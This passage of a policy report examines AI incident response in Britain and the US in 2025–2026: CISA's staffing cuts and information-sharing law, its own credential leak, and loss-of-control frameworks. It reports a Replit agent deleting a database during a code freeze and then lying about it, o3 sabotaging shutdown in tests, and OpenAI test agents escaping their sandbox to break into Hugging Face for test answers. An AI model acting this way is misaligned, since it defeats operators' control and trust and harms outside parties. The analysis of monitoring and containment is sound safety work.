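Britain has come closest to announcing a response plan. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply from Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister. He said only that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register had referred to AI as a "chronic risk". A chronic risk is a long-running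 problem rather than a sudden emergency, and it is hard to write an emergency plan for a problem with no particular starting point.

The government's position changed after the incidents of that summer. On 7 September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that £115 million would fund two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He did not say how the money would be split.

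Five weeks later, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, confirmed that officials were developing plans for incidents in which agents cause serious harm. He said the government needed to be able to diagnose such an incident quickly, limit the danger and help the victims. The first two tasks are close to the Japanese criteria of observability and controllability, but Narayan was discussing systems that the government may neither own nor be able to inspect. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

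Narayan also said the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, as part of possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. A near miss might be an agent that obtains a password it was not supposed to have but is stopped before it does any damage. Reports of such events would give officials realistic material for an exercise, though in October the government had not yet decided what it would ask organisations to report.

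Britain plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades in 2027. It will last several days and probably involve ministers and hundreds of officials. Manx Radio's *UK will run the biggest home defence exercise in decades next year* reports that the exercise will test responses to hostile acts short of conventional war, but that the government has not disclosed the specific threats. Defence Online (2026) reports that it will complement NATO's CMX27 exercise and that the government is also revising its classified crisis plans for the first time since 2004.

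## The American arrangements after the playbook, 2025 to mid-2026

CISA promised regular updates when it published its AI playbook in January 2025. By June 2026 it seems to have neither released a revised edition nor held a third AI tabletop. In August 2025 its web page for the exercises still listed only the two from 2024 and described the playbook as forthcoming.

CISA's checklist can stay useful as it ages if the arrangements behind it hold. A company that filled it in was relying on a federal law to protect it from lawsuits and on officials to read the report and act on it. Over the next eighteen months, the law lapsed twice and about a third of CISA's staff left.

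### A law that kept expiring

Congress passed the 2015 information-sharing law with a ten-year term. Since that term ended, Congress has extended the law mostly by attaching short extensions to government funding bills.

| Date | What happened | Protection for new sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law expired | None for about six weeks |
| 12 November 2025 | The bill that ended a government shutdown revived it | Until 30 January 2026 |
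| 30 January 2026 | The law expired again | None for a few days |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law revived it | Until 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill extended it | Until 11 December 2026 |

During the first lapse, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that companies could still legally share information with the government, but that only information shared before the expiry remained protected.

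Suppose the operators of a small AI app discovered on 10 October 2025 that someone had used a planted prompt to steal a password. Two weeks earlier, the law would have protected a warning to CISA from lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests, and a warning to a competitor from competition law. In October, their lawyer would have had to look for each of these protections in other laws. She might well have decided that the warning was safe to send, but this research can take days, and the checklist was designed for the first morning of an incident.

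Congress may have covered those weeks retroactively. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February renewal as retroactive to the first expiry, while Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* describes it as simply a new date in the statute. Either way, the lawyer could not have counted on retroactive cover in October.

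It is hard to tell how much sharing stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that without the law the government might not know the extent of current threats, and that even the market for selling security services to other companies might collapse. Nothing so drastic seems to have happened. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026) that some organisations had paused their sharing programmes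 entirely during the 2025 lapse.

These accounts are compatible, because Daniel's members joined his group to share and were probably among the last companies that would stop. The effect on newcomers matters more for AI, because some of the AI firms CISA invited to Reston were new to this kind of work. Companies that did stop may also have been slow to return. When the November extension gave them only about two months, Cybersecurity Dive reported that some might not think it worth resuming.

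Another problem is that the law does not specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Daniel thinks the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need, but he wants Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The attacker may be a paying customer who asks a great many ordinary questions. That could be only a breach of the terms of service, which may not count as a cybersecurity threat under the law.

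A ten-year renewal has bipartisan support, and the House Homeland Security Committee approved one unanimously in 2025. Rand Paul, who chairs the corresponding Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants to add a provision barring the government from pressuring social media companies to remove posts, a practice he associates with CISA's work under President Biden. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials. By November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend the law to 2035 through the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

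### Fewer people to call

By early June 2025 CISA had lost roughly 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). Most had taken buyouts or early retirement. In October the Department of Homeland Security began laying off about 176 more people, many and perhaps all of them at CISA. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) put the layoffs at up to 7% of the staff CISA had at the end of May, which implies a workforce of about 2,500 at that time.

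The JCDC, which had organised the AI exercises, shrank more suddenly. Its support contract with the technology firm ICF expired on 25 July 2025 before the department had renewed it. Cybersecurity Dive, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the partnership went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10. The JCDC had few federal employees of its own, so the contractors wrote the memos, arranged the meetings and helped manage relations with more than 100 other agencies, and organising a tabletop consists largely of such work. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on operations but would not describe them. A request for a one-year extension was awaiting approval from the homeland security secretary's office, and it is unclear whether the office ever approved it.

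These losses damaged the most concrete result of the Reston exercise, the knowledge of whom to call. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites an industry source who said in May 2026 that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with, and that CISA's remaining staff no longer seemed empowered to work with industry as they once had. Departing staff often had no successor, and where they did, the personal trust that Cisco's Eric Wenger had valued in the exercises did not transfer automatically.

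Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, defended the agency's record to Congress in January 2026, saying it had helped more than 4,000 victims of cyber incidents in 2025 and assessed over 30,000 incidents. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) reports these figures and a former senior official's view that the changes had made it difficult to maintain strong partnerships with companies. Both could be true, because the figures count the cases CISA handled and don't measure how quickly or how well it handled them. Some experts had doubted how much CISA did for critical infrastructure even before the cuts.

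By spring 2026, the president's budget had proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more posts from CISA, but Nick Andersen, who had become acting director, had told employees that the agency would hire more than 300 people. In *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June that the agency was preparing for this hiring as another senior official left for the White House's cyber office. CISA still had no permanent director. In September, three House Democrats introduced a bill that would require the agency to assess what its workforce could do, according to Starks (2026) in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*.

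CISA was also short of AI expertise and access to the models. Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and by May 2026 it had not replaced her. In April the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. Sabin (2026) reported in *Future of Cybersecurity* that CISA did not have access. There seems to be no later report that CISA obtained the preview, though access to it probably mattered less by July, when Anthropic had rolled out a successor, Mythos 5.

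Testing models was mainly the institute's job, so CISA could have managed with good briefings from agencies with access. But utilities and hospitals were used to hearing from CISA, and if its analysts could not try the model, they had to rely on others to learn which weaknesses it could find and what traces it would leave on a victim's network.

### What the AI Action Plan asked for

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which included several proposals for handling AI incidents. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing institute within NIST, was to work with industry to ensure that AI was covered in response standards and frameworks, and in the "fly-away kits" of equipment that response teams carry to a victim's site.

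The administration also wanted CISA to revise its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), rather than the AI playbook the JCDC had just written. The 2024 document gives federal civilian agencies procedures for conducting a response, on which the AI playbook offers least. Under the revision, each agency's head of information security would have to coordinate with its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* explains that agencies would then update their own playbooks to match. The request was sensible because security and AI staff often work separately.

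Another proposal was an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. According to AEI's *AI in the Cyber Trenches*, it would let government and industry exchange threat intelligence, vulnerability alerts and advice on reducing damage. The energy, finance, transport and water sectors already have such centres, including WaterISAC for water.

The administration proposed no new spending for the plan, as CyberScoop noted, so agencies that were losing staff had to find people to do the work. Four months later, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, was still recommending that CISA involve AI companies in revising the response playbooks and that the new centre include the AI industry. The August 2024 edition of the federal playbooks seems to be the latest. No AI sharing centre of the proposed kind seems to have opened by June 2026, when *AI Integrity* was still calling for a centre for the most advanced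 developers.

CAISI's task went a little further, since NIST held its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The workshop was a step towards guidance, but still a long way from equipment a response team could take to a victim. CAISI was also disrupted that spring, when the administration pushed out the center's new leader after four days because of his past work with Anthropic.

The closest thing to the proposed centre came in July 2026. The White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes the aim as using AI to find and patch software flaws. That is valuable, but it differs from sharing reports of incidents in AI systems.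 A hospital whose AI agent began behaving strangely, without an identifiable software flaw, would have had no obvious reason to contact a vulnerability clearinghouse.

CISA's part in the White House's AI work remained small. Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (November 2026) that public discussion of the president's AI task force had left out the agency. Experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

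### CISA's own leaked passwords

On 14 May 2026 Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security firm GitGuardian, found a public folder called "Private-CISA" on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The folder had been public for almost six months and held 844 megabytes of CISA's material, including administrator credentials for three cloud servers and a list of unencrypted passwords for dozens of internal systems. According to SC Media, it belonged to an employee of Nightwing, a CISA contractor.

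Valadon had trouble alerting CISA. He emailed the contractor, filed a report through CISA's vulnerability disclosure platform, tried personal contacts and finally turned to the journalist Brian Krebs (GitGuardian, 2026). Krebs contacted CISA on 15 May, and the folder came down within 26 hours of Valadon's discovery. Removing the folder did not disable the keys, which somebody may already have copied. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that CISA took more than 48 hours to invalidate the cloud keys and many of the other exposed secrets.

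KrebsOnSecurity also reports Valadon's statement that CISA had ignored nine earlier automated alerts. This may be a little unfair, because GitGuardian sends such alerts to the account that exposed the data, in this case a contractor's personal account, and CISA's own staff may never have seen them.

In July CISA published an account of the incident by its acting chief information officer and acting head of information security. They wrote that the agency "had missed creating a GitHub/Cloud playbook" and had spent time writing one early in the response. CISA did have a general playbook, but it did not cover leaks through GitHub or cloud services. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) overstated the gap by summarising it as having no incident response playbook.

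The omission is striking because CISA's January 2025 AI playbook had used a similar leak, from Clearview AI's code repository, to teach other organisations. Sixteen months later, CISA had still not written instructions for its own staff based on that lesson.

The right playbook would have saved some time by specifying who revokes keys, who contacts GitHub, and where outsiders should send a warning. It would have done less about the slow replacement of the keys, which CISA blamed on the complexity of its systems and their connections to federal and industry partners. A timed drill in which staff actually replaced a set of keys would have exposed the delay, but a tabletop probably would not.

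CISA did have good logs, and from them investigators established that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside the agency's own environments and that no mission data had been exposed. Without those logs, the agency could not have determined whether it had suffered a near miss or a break-in, however good its playbook. Nothing published about the case links the leak to the staff cuts, and a contractor could have made the same mistake at a fully staffed agency.

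The confusion over reporting may be the most worrying part for AI companies. They were supposed to send CISA even tentative suspicions about their models, yet in this case a professional with a clear, urgent warning could not get through by the official route. The agency says it is making its channels easier to use. It also advises other organisations to hold a hot wash and write an after-action report after an incident. CISA published its lessons from this leak within two months, which it has not done for either of its AI tabletops.

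## Does incident response suit AI that acts on its own? The debate before July 2026

Nobody doubted that a playbook would have helped CISA with its leaked passwords, but it was less clear whether incident response suits an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. On 14 May 2026, the day Valadon found the passwords, NIST opened its workshop on AI incidents by asking whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from other incidents. The speakers disagreed, and so did the few researchers who had written about loss of control.

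### A deleted database

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a useful test case from 2025, in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. A code freeze, a ban on changes to the software, was in force, and the agent had been told repeatedly to change nothing. After the deletion it invented more than 4,000 user records that would pass automatic checks. It also said falsely that the deletion could not be undone, which delayed the repair.

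No outsider took part, and the agent had working access to the database. This resembles the cases that CISA's January 2025 definition leaves in doubt.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception and a rudimentary form of self-preservation in the agent's behaviour. They may be right, but the explanation could be more mundane: language models often produce plausible text and data when they have lost track of the facts. The response cycle can be tested on these events without knowing why the agent acted as it did.

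### What each stage depends on

Incident responders normally assume there is an intruder. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes the usual sequence, in which an attacker phishes a password, moves through the network, takes data and leaves traces. After the Replit deletion, there was no point of entry to find and nobody to lock out. The useful questions were what the agent had permission to do, what instructions people had given it, and why it didn't follow them.

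Besides target and deceiver, Nelson lists a third role for AI in an incident, "force-multiplier", such as an AI that carries out an attack campaign autonomously. But a force-multiplier works for an attacker or a defender, and the Replit agent worked for neither. Its deletion of a database fits better in NIST's proposed category of misuse and malfunction, which requires harm but no attacker. However, NIST suggested concentrating on harm to national security and public safety, so the loss of one company's database might still be left out.

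The missing attacker matters less than it seems. A team can stop a deletion without knowing whether anyone wanted it.

Detection depends on the victim recognising that something is wrong. Security software looks for anomalies, such as a login from an unfamiliar country, but this agent was operating where it was supposed to. In the abstracts collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity argues that the signs of trouble are now found in the model's reasoning. James Perry, who leads incident response at CrowdStrike, adds that AI infrastructure is often short-lived and unlogged, so there may be no record to examine.

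A simple alarm could still have caught the deletion, because a code freeze is a clear rule and software can flag any change to a live database, whatever the agent's reasons. Most instructions are vaguer. If a manager tells an agent to tidy up the customer records, no rule identifies which deletions she wanted.

Lambros argues that to contain an agent, teams must restrict what it has authority to do, rather than seal off part of a network. Withdrawing the Replit agent's permission to change the database would have prevented further damage and left the agent available for examination. In the same collection, Robert Saul, who runs the team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that helps customers with security incidents, describes harder choices, such as stopping an agent halfway through a task or cutting off a document store that other systems need. An agent interrupted while transferring payments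 between two systems might leave some payments recorded twice.

Containment may also have to last a long time. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it is deployed, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks and the owner needs a way to handle the system in the meantime. It also recommends that policies specify when to watch a misbehaving system and when to stop it. Security teams sometimes watch a human intruder to learn how far the intrusion has gone, but that is a poor choice with an agent that can delete a database in seconds.

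Recovery depends on returning to a state known to be good. The deleted data could be restored, but the agent had no such state. Nobody had tampered with it, so reinstalling the same version would have brought back the same behaviour. The poisoned email filter in the Reston scenario was easier to recover because its owner could retrain it without the bad examples. Microsoft warns that bad behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, later adjustments, the user's context and retrieved documents, and that investigators may never isolate a single defect. A company might therefore have to put an agent back to work with fewer permissions, without knowing why it failed.

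Finally, investigators need to check an agent's account against records it cannot alter. Security teams already keep copies of logs elsewhere because human intruders delete them. The Replit agent created a less familiar problem, because people asked the agent itself about the damage and got a false answer. The records it invented could also have misled anyone who checked only that the database contained records.

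They may also need to reproduce the failure. Lambros warns that investigations fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. He presumably means a record of the model version, instructions, data and tools in use at the time. Without one, a team could rerun the agent a hundred times without seeing it delete anything.

### Failures with no attacker

Brennen works for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that finds technology for US intelligence agencies. Her slides cite a 2021 analysis, done with the law firm BNH.AI, of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021. Of these, 95% (about 161) involved no attacker.

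The percentage depends largely on how an incident is defined. In-Q-Tel counts any undesirable or unexpected AI behaviour that causes harm or might cause it. Its unintentional category includes "unauthorized decisions", which seems similar to the Replit case, but also discrimination, user error and decisions that nobody can explain. Most of those 161 incidents would not count under CISA's definition, and attackers would account for nearly all of the rest.

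The analysis also depends on what journalists hear about. They are likely to cover a biased hiring tool, but a company whose model weights have been stolen has good reason not to disclose the theft. The analysis also ended before companies used language-model agents widely, so it cannot show how often agents exceed their instructions. But it does show that AI systems regularly cause harm without an attacker, and a team that has prepared only for intruders will have no plan for those cases.

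In-Q-Tel built HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise, around such failures. In one 60-minute scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos after others have used it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. A card version has twenty opening incidents, including a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, and none mentions a hacker. One inject wipes out most of the logs from the time of the incident. In another, the best engineers can't find the root cause.

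Those two injects are harder for the players than anything in the French exercise, where the supplier found the poisoned data within three days. But most of the AI systems in the game give wrong answers or make bad judgements, so the game is better practice for handling a faulty product than for handling an agent that carries out a long task in a way its owner has forbidden.

### The case for ordinary response with additions

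In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) argues that responding to AI incidents is "not a new discipline". He says teams apply the same planning cycle to new assets, new colleagues and new kinds of failure. He reports that the AWS customers who respond fastest to incidents involving AI are better prepared, but don't have more tools or bigger teams. Before an incident, they control the identities they give to software, collect logs and work out their containment decisions.

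The database deletion supports him. The code freeze existed only as an instruction, so it depended on the agent following it. Removing the agent's permission to change the live database would have enforced the freeze regardless of why the agent acted. Restricted permissions, tested backups and protected logs are old ideas, and together they would have prevented or repaired nearly everything that went wrong.

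The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) develops this approach in more detail by assigning AI tasks to each of NIST's six functions. Under Govern, for example, a company decides who may deploy new model weights. Under Respond, it restores a safe earlier copy of the model, slows down access or revokes leaked keys. The coalition's sample chart makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and the AI engineers responsible for doing it. Deciding this in advance would avoid an argument that could take up the first hour of an incident.

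But the additions do not yet cover the Replit case. Although the coalition lists harmful outputs and gradual loss of accuracy as types of AI incident, all six of its sample playbooks begin with an attack, such as poisoned training data or text planted in an agent's memory. None is for an agent that disobeys its owner. Saul's evidence is similarly limited. Unlike most evidence in this debate, it comes from real incidents, but they are security incidents and he gives no figures.

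### The case for new signs, thresholds and authorities

Lambros thinks the incident response cycle still applies to AI, but that each phase has one weakness, which agents worsen until current plans stop working. He rejects both the claim that existing plans already cover AI and the claim that everyone should start over.

RAND's July 2025 report on loss of control found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to it or which warning signs best indicate it. Detection relied on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. It also recommends that governments consider compulsory reporting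 and protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

A security team can't arrange this by itself. It can withdraw one agent's permissions, but it can't make a developer withdraw a model from thousands of other customers, and whoever has that authority has to know when to use it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues try to supply the missing thresholds. They borrow a method called indications and warning, which American intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. An indicator is a behaviour that would suggest a coming loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

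- scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's;
- manipulation of vulnerable people, or of the system's own operators;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal that happened to work in training;
- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour during use.

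The indications then determine a warning level.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
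| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The Replit deletion is hard to place on the scale. As an isolated incident in real use, it belongs at Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in it (deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming), which is enough for Level 3. It also involved measurable harm and, on their reading, deliberate concealment, which are signs of Level 4. They do not make clear whether Level 4 requires all of its signs or only one. An official could therefore defend Level 2, 3 or 4, and the scale does not specify an action or decision-maker for any of them.

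Some of the indicators are also too broad. As an example of goal misgeneralization, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code. People write insecure code too, and a warning system that reacted to it would go off constantly. Unauthorised acquisition of resources is a much more practical indicator. Its signs include unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permission, which security teams already watch for.

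There is fairly good evidence that models can behave in these ways. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced such behaviour in some models but did not eliminate it. The evidence that the seven indicators would predict a serious loss of control is much weaker, because no such event had occurred to test them on. Cold War analysts could at least study how armies had prepared for earlier wars. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist", which is in tension with their promise to move the subject from theory to real risk.

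Even a rough scale could save time, though. IST ran two tabletops with elements of a loss-of-control incident and concluded that people did not understand the consequences of such an incident. A government that had agreed on a scale beforehand could avoid the debate that held up officials in RAND's European exercises and start by deciding what to do.

### When a response would come too late

The Replit agent stopped being a danger once people intervened. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. Firewalls and malware detection would still be essential, but they might not be enough.

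*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguished degrees of loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on that work but considers only the worst cases. It uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. The Replit deletion would not meet this definition, because there was a straightforward way to regain control.

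If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, and all the useful work has to happen beforehand. Gruetzemacher calls this work resilience. Autonomous robots, for example, might need regular cryptographic authorisation from equipment that people control, and power stations might keep a physical shutdown that no software can override. The aim is to make otherwise unrecoverable situations recoverable, even if the damage is severe. He considers this politically easier than slowing AI development, and more certain than waiting for researchers to work out how to give AI the right goals.

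Gruetzemacher divides incidents by cause when regaining control is extremely costly but possible. An incident is adversarial if an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental if control is lost for structural reasons, for instance because many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them. He then sets out three classes of containment based on severity.

| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
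|---|---|---|
| 0: no more than one data centre disrupted | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI against it | Automatic off switches, sealed test environments, human approval of decisions |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, controls on computing power |
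| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, separation of infrastructure across borders |

Gruetzemacher proposes that measures against an adversarial system escalate step by step, with each staying in force until someone verifies that it has worked. For accidents, he wants "circuit breakers", which act automatically and are quick to reset. In both cases he keeps the order security teams use, with containment first, then removal of the threat, then recovery. A government that restored the networks before removing the threat would expose them to it again.

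A government must know which column applies before it can use the table. The Replit case shows how hard that is, because a team that saw scheming would treat the deletion as adversarial and a team that saw a software fault would treat it as an accident. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, a large omission that he counts among its main limitations. He says a response should still work when detection and verification work poorly, yet he also requires extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, which could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. He also lists circuit breakers for Class 2, but considers them generally unsuitable there because of the consequences of a false alarm.

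His rule for when to act also needs adjusting. He proposes that a government move to a higher class when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage containment would cause, which could be much too late if the incident is still growing. It makes more sense to compare the cost of containment with the further harm it would prevent. If containment costs *C* and would avert harm *D* in a real emergency, and the probability of a real emergency is *p*, it is worth doing when *pD* is greater than *C*. Suppose a shutdown would cost $10 billion and has a one-in-twenty chance of averting $500 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $25 billion, so the government should act even if little damage has occurred. Gruetzemacher comes close to this when he writes that the threat must exceed the cost of a Class 2 shutdown. However, nobody has a reliable way to estimate *p*.

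Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, also put prevention first. They want Chinese regulators to require developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards that would take effect when tests show a model has a dangerous capability. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidelines issued that September set four severity levels for incidents involving generative AI. The proposal covers the first two phases of China's emergency system, prevention and early warning, so response and recovery would still need their own plans.

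The case for prevention is strongest where failure would be irreversible, and it holds even if such a failure is unlikely. It is a weaker argument for neglecting response. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without significant new regulation, only the developers are likely to be able to stop an adversarial incident while it is still in Class 0, and he wants them to write plans for doing so. Ordinary logs, permissions and off switches would be most useful at this stage.

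### Borrowed from reactors, markets and fires

Since no severe loss of control had occurred, Gruetzemacher and Zhang and colleagues had to rely largely on comparisons with other kinds of emergency. These comparisons vary in quality.

Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers are modeled on those of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, and on power grids and nuclear reactors, which disconnect or shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. These work because there is an agreed measure and someone who can stop the system. A stock exchange, for example, tracks prices and runs the market. There was no agreed measure for AI agents, which run on many companies' machines in many countries. The analogy works well within one company, which can count the records an agent deletes and stop it at a limit, but it is much less convincing for a whole country.

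The escalation ladder comes from nuclear strategy, where each step is partly a signal to the other side. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his own ladder is more about keeping the response proportionate and deciding who may authorise it than about signalling. But he also argues that strong preparations could deter an AI system from trying to take control. This assumes that the system knows about the preparations and weighs its chances. In tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. This is weak support at best, because behaving well during a test is very different from being deterred by national preparations such as food reserves.

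Earthquakes are a poor model for an adversary because they do not react to anyone's plans, but disaster planning still helps with the consequences. A town that has lost power needs water and medicine whether the cause was an earthquake, a hacker or a government's decision to shut down the grid.

Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. But people learned much of what they put in building codes by investigating fires. Developers will likewise need reports of small failures to know which safeguards to require, and those reports depend on somebody detecting the failure, preserving the evidence and telling others. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told the NIST workshop that existing records of AI incidents rely on second-hand accounts and lack information about the systems involved, according to NIST's abstracts. She recommended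 a federal database with compulsory disclosure and confidential reporting.

The comparison with ordinary cyber response has the most evidence, because agents run on computers and security teams have already handled incidents involving them. But Saul, Lambros and the Coalition for Secure AI write mainly for organisations that run the AI system themselves. The people dealing with the Replit deletion could question the agent, restrict it and restore the data. An organisation that somebody else's agent had broken into could not question or restrict the agent. Its security team would see what looked like an ordinary intruder, and could close the entry point and lock the account. To stop the agent itself, the team would have to find out who was running it and reach them.

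## The summer of 2026: AI models break into outside systems

For about a week in July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish AI models and datasets, dealt with a break-in by an AI agent. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at the time that the agent was OpenAI's.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. To measure their full ability, it ran the test, called ExploitGym, without the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking (OpenAI, 2026). The isolation of the test environment failed, and the agents reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and, without being told to attack the company, broke in to get them.

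| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 to 13 | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's production systems |
| Week of 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts it out |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes an account and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
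| 19 | An internal alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and realise they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 | OpenAI adds that the agents also used four accounts on four other services |

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published later. Earlier accounts differ slightly. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the escape at around 9 July and OpenAI's discovery of it at 18 or 19 July.

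METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. People had previously believed there were one or two. The six days would match OpenAI's dates if METR counted from 8 July, when agents first tried to fetch test material from Hugging Face. The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

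Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, but they took three more days to work out that OpenAI's agent was responsible.

The two companies made the connection using ordinary evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI machine.

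### Two alarms before the escape

On 27 June, eleven days before the agents reached the internet on 8 July, an OpenAI security tool had detected something inside the research network searching other machines for ways in. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Their mistake is understandable, because an analyst who sees hacking and learns that it comes from a hacking test will probably conclude that the test is working.

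The second alarm came on 5 July, after heavy use by agents had made an internal software service unavailable. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The next day they reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were on the internet.

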